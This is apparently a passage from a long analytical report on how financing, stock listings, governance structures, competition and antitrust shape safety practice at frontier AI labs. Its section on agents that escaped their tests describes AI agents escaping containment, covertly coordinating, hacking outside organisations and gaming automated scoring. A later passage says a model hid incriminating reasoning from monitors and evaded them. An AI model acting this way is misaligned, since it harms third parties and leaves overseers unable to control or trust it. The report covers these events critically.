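Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has agreed to finance Anthropic's rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November, as Zinner describes. Under the loan agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent with notes, which are promises to pay later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion if it stayed unpaid for five years. Paying with notes makes it easier for Anthropic to get through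 a slow quarter, but it has to earn more later.

Several deals also tie funding to growth:

- Google can make tens of billions of dollars of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, Rijo found. The filing blacks out the targets.
- In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to AllMind.
- AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, according to Zinner.
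- AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises.

Under terms like these, a lab that slows down can lose funding automatically, without any supplier having to complain. Zinner cautions that having such contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that one has delayed or rushed a particular model this way.

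### Stock listings and employee shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. The company and a few existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion of stock to the public, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares (Anthropic, 2026). It was the largest listing ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI said on June 8 that it had confidentially filed for its own listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). It now plans to list in 2027.

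A listed company publishes results every quarter, and investors react to them within minutes. Anthropic faced a similar reaction before it listed. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which would be exceptional for almost any other company, but investors had hoped for more. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the news cut the company's expected value by about 4%, or $60 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October.

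OpenAI's preparations for its planned IPO show how a financial goal can affect everyday decisions. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" its guiding measure in a memo. With discounting, a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 20%, for example, $10 billion of sales counts as only $8.3 billion if it arrives a year late. Staff who follow this measure would count a delay as a loss even if every customer waited. The measure also leaves out costs and any harm to other people.

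OpenAI has already changed its product to raise money. It began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called ads a "last resort", as Landymore recounts. The episode suggests that a chief executive's stated reluctance may not last when the company is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, though ads in a chatbot are far from catastrophic.

Employees also have money at stake. Fortune (2026) predicted that Anthropic's listing would make hundreds of its employees millionaires. A researcher who argues for a delay may be arguing against their own financial interests and those of their colleagues. The threat of losing shares can also keep former staff quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the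 report.

Observers disagree about how far this pressure has changed Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's worry about AI is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay the listing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, its safety policy required it to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic is willing to limit its pace only if the rest of the industry does too.

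But Anthropic has also turned down business. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes how the Department of Defense labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the department's action in March 2026. The case shows that Anthropic will bear some commercial cost for a principle. It is weaker evidence about how the company would treat a long delay, because refusing one customer's terms costs much less than falling behind its rivals.

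### What gets researched and published

Companies have dominated the most expensive AI research for years. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* uses a broader count of notable models and attributes nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Universities can't match the companies' chips or salaries. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

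As a result, the companies largely decide which questions about frontier models anyone can study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since 2022. They found few or no papers on some topics, such as the risks when many AI systems interact, and did not expect commercial incentives to fill these gaps. Customers pay for more reliable chatbots, but universities that want to do safety research with no commercial use may lack the computing power.

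Amodei gives two counterexamples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He says Anthropic funded interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, for about four years when it had no commercial value. He also says the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months and may have missed the chance to launch before ChatGPT. He chose these examples himself to answer a question about whether the company's mission was just marketing, and they come from a period when Anthropic had almost no revenue and far smaller bills. Nobody has a comparable example from the period since the company took on hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

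Labs rarely disclose how much of their computing power or staff they give to safety. OpenAI made the clearest promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks). People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that the team never received that share. OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after announcing it.

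Publication has also become more restricted. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers persuade several colleagues before publishing. One employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Google is among the richest companies in the world, so debt can't be the main reason for the restrictions. A more likely reason is that Google saw a rival profit from its published work.

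Secrecy isn't always bad for safety. If DeepMind keeps a faster training method to itself, rivals will take longer to catch up. Users and other labs do need to know about a model's weaknesses, though, and companies have just as strong a commercial reason to hide them. A careful company could publish its safety work and keep its training methods secret, but many results are useful for both safety and training.

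Money also affects which capabilities the labs pursue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This research could leave people less time to notice and correct a dangerous mistake. It could also let a lab improve its models faster than its rivals, so a company with $900 billion of bills would find the research hard to give up.

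### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders expected some of these pressures and tried to build a company that could resist them. They started it as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Its board controlled the subsidiary, so on paper it could overrule every investor.

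The board used its power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision within days (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and offered jobs to the whole staff, so the threat was believable. The employees also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though many trusted Altman more than a board that had barely explained its decision.

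Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's firing. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded that the board had lost trust in him, and that product safety and the pace of development were not the cause. In both accounts, the board had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not keep him from returning.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, had to be satisfied that the plan did not shortchange the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The conversion went ahead that October and removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about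 26% in the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time.

The attorneys general attached conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk standards.
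- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and cannot be a director of the company.

These are strong powers, and the second condition goes further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh profit. One weakness is that, at the time of the conversion, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was also a director of the company. If the company's directors neglected safety, the foundation would have to remove people who were also on its own board. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price, and it will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a major release.

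Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, tried to undo the change in court. He argued in *Musk v. OpenAI* that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict left the foundation with the control that the attorneys general had arranged, and did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors.

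### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors as an outside check. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Holders of ordinary votes elect the other three directors, and the founders have 50.1% of those votes, enough to fill all three seats on their own.

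Anthropic's founders have far more votes than their shares alone would give them, so an activist investor can't buy enough stock to take over the company and force it to hurry. But the founders also have a large financial interest of their own. Amodei owns about 2% of the company (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*), which is worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Dubach notes, which should weaken that interest somewhat.

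In principle, the directors whom the Trust elects could outvote the founders and replace Amodei as chief executive. The Trust has chosen directors including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, but it has not publicly removed a director or opposed a release. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026. That left three directors on each side, and under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties. Until the Trust filled the seat, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote in a dispute with the Trust's directors.

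Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. Employees will get a special class of shares that carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits, and Rijo reports that they lose these shares if they join a competitor. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders have a formal way to overrule the Trust. Many of them also own ordinary shares, which would fall in value if the Trust insisted on a long delay.

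Anthropic gave the check on its trustees to people who share the company's financial interest in growth. Some check is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's but could not easily remove the board when its decisions drove away Unilever investors.

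Whether the Trust would ever use its powers also depends on its members. Anthropic describes it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without much technical knowledge would have to rely on the company's staff to tell them that a model was dangerous.

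Anthropic's legal duty to consider the people its conduct affects, as well as its shareholders, is a weaker safeguard than the Trust. Anthropic explains in the prospectus that it has this duty because it is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Someone who feared that a new model would endanger the public could not use this duty to challenge its release without owning that many shares.

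## What competition has done to safety practice at AI companies

Competition and high costs give AI companies reasons to test less and release sooner. Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company has done so from its release dates, published policies or what its staff tell reporters, but they can rarely tell why. A company that cuts its testing time may be hurrying to beat a rival, or it may have automated the tests.

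### Testing time and missing documents

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model, o3. The newspaper's sources said testing had become less thorough and blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, so a week may be too short to find the worst problems. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

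As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, shortly after these reports. Under the new version, every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, follows only if an internal safety group asks for it. Automation can save weeks on a test with a clear right answer, but it is less useful for finding a danger that nobody thought to test for. The change in testing time is fairly well established, and insiders say competition caused it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much less thorough the testing became.

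Several companies also released models before publishing the documents that describe their risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and made it free to the public within days. It published the model card, which summarizes a model's tests and known weaknesses, on April 16. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. It said the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and was criticized for it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later.

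Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the company was launching Gemini models faster to keep up with the industry. So competition is a likely reason for the early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it explains the missing model card less well. If Google had finished its safety tests, it could have published a summary on the day of the release without losing any of its lead. Google may have cared more about shipping the model than about explaining it.

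### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI must first do the following:

- confirm that the rival has actually done this
- judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
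- keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The last condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies followed this rule, neither could undercut the other, because each would have to stay the safer of the two. But a single careless rival could still lead both to lower their safeguards, as GovAI warned. The condition about overall risk might not stop them, since each could argue that one more dangerous model adds little once a similar one is available.

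OpenAI clearly wrote this clause to deal with competition. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used it, and if it hasn't, the clause has not made any model less safe. OpenAI's safety group also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, by taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions do not apply to those decisions.

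Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to match safeguards to what its models could do, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became too capable for its security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard was meant to stop most criminals and hackers, but not the most determined governments, from stealing a model. Anthropic expected to need its strongest restrictions rarely, because it could usually find a temporary fix.

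The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, and only if the model is "highly capable", which at the time meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

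| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, but Anthropic may lower its requirements if the rival poses a serious risk | No promise to delay |

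The last row describes a close race with a careless rival, where theory predicts the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic had already allowed for this situation in a footnote to its 2025 policy. The company said it might lower its standards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The 2026 rewrite made this exception the main approach.

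Anthropic says that competition is part of the reason for the change. The new policy describes a "collective action problem", in which a careful company that pauses lets the least careful ones set the pace. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they end. The US government had also become less interested in safety rules, and no single company could provide some of the security that the old policy pointed towards. A report by the research organization RAND called protection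 against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

A company without rivals would face the same unclear tests and the same security problem, but it could wait until it had solved them. Anthropic says it is not waiting because others would go ahead. This makes the rewrite the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, even though a company would rather blame its rivals than admit it wants revenue. The effect on Anthropic's models is less clear, because the company wrote in February that no careful developer had yet had to pause while others went ahead, so it was changing a rule for the future.

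Critics took the change as a breach of trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. He reports that many people now expect its safety efforts not to interfere with its business plans. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also treats the promise to pause as central to the original policy. Anthropic has since softened the wording. In April it explained that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that "we would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover, which is still not a promise to pause.

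The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

The original policy is also some of the best evidence that competition can improve safety. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. However, Anthropic first dropped the promises that were hardest to keep, once keeping them might become expensive.

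### Outside scorecards

The best-known comparison of the companies is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Reviewers grade each company in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, using 37 indicators and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute then converts the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F. These are the results from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July:

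| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
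| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

No company earned more than a D+ for "existential safety", meaning its plans for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The grades depend on policies and openness as well as technical work. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without making any model safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

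In an interview carried by Magzter in December 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the low grades on a lack of regulation that puts companies in "a race to the bottom". The index can't be used to test that claim, because all nine companies face strong competition. Competition might explain why none of them gets an A, but something else has to explain why Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral, such as how worried the founders are about catastrophe or how much money each company has for safety staff. The weakest companies mostly trail the leaders in capability. They may be neglecting safety to catch up, or they may think their models are not yet dangerous enough to need elaborate precautions.

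### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the agents had been on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they also hacked other companies. When Anthropic checked its own tests, it found that several Claude models had broken into three organizations, starting as early as April. The known damage was limited in both cases.

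OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

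The trouble usually began with agents whose test was impossible to pass because of a design mistake. These agents looked for ways to trick the automated scoring. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

This explains what the agents were trying to do, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the company ran its own inquiry, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training. Redwood Research notes that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also considered that a harsh report might discourage companies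 from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, none of which concern commercial pressure.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity in the incident to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Redwood estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, accounted for about 5% of it. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that OpenAI was rushing a product to market.

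But a company can also save time and money on safety inside its own laboratory. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools, and had concentrated on those it considered riskiest. The wider monitoring it introduced after the incident uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company in a close race would want to avoid that expense. OpenAI has not said that expense was the reason for the earlier gaps, and it may have misjudged which runs and tests were most dangerous.

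The incidents at Anthropic make it harder to blame one careless company. They could equally be evidence that competition makes every lab careless or that nobody yet knows how to contain such capable agents.

### Decisions that cost the companies something

OpenAI slowed down after the July incident without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On August 18 it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same account, based on what OpenAI told reporters.

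This pause is evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone, but the evidence is limited because the pause was short and served OpenAI's own interests. The agents had compromised OpenAI's systems as well as other companies', so OpenAI had good reason to stop even if it cared nothing about outsiders. A long pause to prevent harm mainly to the public would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, had a similar short delay. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework, for hacking. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The 2025 framework had said that OpenAI expected to update its rules before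 any model became Critical, but on August 18 OpenAI was still planning the rewrite.

Astra seems to have been safer than its predecessor in most ways. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. But it was better at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI relies on to detect misbehavior. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it while still investigating this problem. A more patient company might have waited, though OpenAI could fairly reply that Astra's predecessor behaved worse.

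In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic wanted them to be able to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a while, but it was also short of computing power, so it probably lost less than a company with spare chips would have.

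Less detail is available about the other revenue that Anthropic says it has sacrificed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Anthropic clearly accepted a commercial loss when it refused the Pentagon's terms. To judge most of its other decisions, outsiders would need to know how much money was at stake and what the company would have done without a safety concern.

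Companies have also begun to let outsiders see more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving evaluators from groups such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Such access could embarrass a company and slow its work, but Anthropic promised it without requiring rivals to do the same.

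METR's work at OpenAI gives some idea of how such access works. The investigators had planned to stay two days. When they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller records, which METR believes greatly improved the report. But OpenAI chose the questions and could remove non-public information from the published version. A bank can't stop its supervisor from examining particular accounts, so embedded evaluators will need more freedom than METR had to work as Amodei describes.

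### Why the cause is hard to establish

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one unusual chief executive can change the overall pattern of safety practice. No comparable company builds them without competing, so nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved without competitors.

As competition grew between 2023 and 2026, models also became far more capable, companies automated their tests, and US politics turned away from regulation. California and the European Union nevertheless introduced new requirements, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to meet them. California's law makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives them a legal reason to promise less. This probably matters less for Anthropic's rewrite, because Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy, but it could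 explain vaguer language elsewhere.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with something to gain or lose. Companies readily announce pauses but have no reason to disclose tests they skipped. Employees who talk to reporters are more likely to be unhappy with their employer than those who stay silent. Even Anthropic's statement about competition, the most candid admission, is a company's explanation of its own behavior.

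For every major model, a company could disclose when training ended, when testers got access, which tests they had planned and which they finished, and whether the release date moved. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch. The most useful cases would be those where a rival's launch slipped for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a late delivery of chips. If a company regularly used the extra time for more testing, competition had probably been limiting its testing. If it kept its original release date and tests, something else was determining the schedule.

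METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to allow independent investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. These investigations could help explain why a model misbehaved. To learn whether commercial pressure contributed, investigators would also need to know who decided to leave the system unmonitored, what monitoring would have cost, and whether anyone objected. Those answers are in the company's budgets, emails and meeting notes, which OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover.

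## How antitrust law could break up or separate AI companies

Some of the pressure on AI companies comes from the ties between them. Google, for example, is Anthropic's supplier, investor and rival. Antitrust law could cut such ties in two ways. A court that finds a violation can order a structural remedy, such as a sale. Or a legislature can forbid companies to combine certain businesses, even if none of them has broken the law.

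American courts rarely order break-ups. The last giant the government split was the telephone monopoly AT&T, which agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. US agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

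| Case | What the government wanted to separate | Did the court find a violation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (filed 1998) | Windows from other software | Yes | Appeals court threw out the split in 2001 |
| Google search (filed 2020) | Chrome, and possibly Android later | Yes, in 2024 | Conduct remedies in 2025, now on appeal |
| Meta (filed 2020) | Instagram and WhatsApp | No | FTC lost in 2025 |
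| Google advertising (filed 2023) | Ad exchange and publishers' ad server | Yes, in 2025 | Conduct remedies in 2026 |

A plaintiff who wants a break-up under Section 2 of the Sherman Act has to win on market definition, monopoly power and unlawful conduct, and then persuade the judge that milder remedies would not be enough.

### Defining a market that keeps changing

The FTC's case against Meta failed because the market had changed. The agency sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It counted Snapchat as a competitor but left out TikTok and YouTube, where people mostly watch videos by strangers. By the trial in 2025, people mostly did that on Meta's apps too. Judge James Boasberg found that friends' posts took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram.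 When TikTok was briefly unavailable in the US that January, many of its users turned to Meta's apps. Boasberg therefore included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which left Meta with too small a share to be a monopolist. Even if Meta had had a monopoly years earlier, the FTC had to prove that it still had one.

This problem would be worse in an AI case. ChatGPT did not exist when the government filed its cases against Google search and Meta. A definition of "AI chatbots" that seems sensible in 2026 could look odd by the time a trial ends in 2030.

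The result also depends on what the court counts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the search case includes two estimates. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, with Gemini at 7% and Claude at 3%. Google estimated the following March that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and five rivals about 495 million combined, which gives ChatGPT about 71% of the total. Neither is a good measure of business spending on coding tools. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's.

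### Proving monopoly power

Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large, long-lasting market share that new companies can't easily erode. In a 1945 case against the aluminum company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and was nearly 95% on phones.

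A plaintiff would have a hard time persuading a court that any one company has a monopoly in models. ChatGPT's share might look like a monopoly if it had lasted as long as Google's share of search. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the Google search case, found in 2025 that generative AI was "highly competitive". New companies such as DeepSeek had quickly built strong models, investors had plenty of money for them, and no lab stayed far ahead for long. Anthropic's rise since then supports that finding.

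Chips are a better target for antitrust action because Nvidia's large market share is harder for competitors to reduce. Many developers have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching is expensive. Google's TPUs are a growing alternative, but customers still depend heavily on Nvidia.

Cloud computing is concentrated too, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google share the business. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market. Neither is a monopolist by Hand's standard, and US courts have mostly refused to treat several companies as sharing one monopoly. Section 2 is therefore not much use against the cloud companies as a group, although they own stakes in the leading labs and control much of the computing power those labs use.

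### Proving unlawful conduct

Google paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion in 2021, largely to make its search engine the default on their products. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that these agreements were exclusive in practice. About half of all US searches went through these defaults, so rivals could not get enough searches to learn from and improve. That made investing in a rival search engine less attractive, which protected Google further.

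A similar case against Nvidia would need evidence that the company used its power to keep customers from buying other chips, for example by delaying deliveries to anyone who did.

Antitrust law usually lets a monopolist refuse to help a competitor. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), and Mehta relied on such precedent when he rejected a claim that Google had kept features for Microsoft's ads out of one of its advertising tools. If chips were scarce and Google served Gemini before Claude, Anthropic might be able to sue for breach of contract but would probably have no case under Section 2. This is a serious gap in the law for anyone worried about cloud companies favoring their own models.

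Exclusive contracts are easier to challenge. In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft in a federal court in California over the agreement that had made it OpenAI's only cloud supplier. They alleged that Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant, had used the agreement to restrict OpenAI's computing power, and that this had made ChatGPT more expensive and worse. Their theory is plausible, because OpenAI often complained of being short of chips. But OpenAI had accepted exclusivity in return for billions of dollars that it needed to build ChatGPT, and a court would have to weigh that benefit against the harm. Microsoft had also loosened the agreement by then, so the best outcome the users can hope for is damages for past harm, which would not separate the two companies.

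### Why judges refuse to order break-ups

In the Microsoft case, the appeals court agreed that the company had broken the law but threw out the order to split it, partly because the trial judge had held no hearing on the remedy. The court also said that a break-up requires a "significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the company's monopoly power, whereas for liability it is enough to show that the conduct could help a monopolist.

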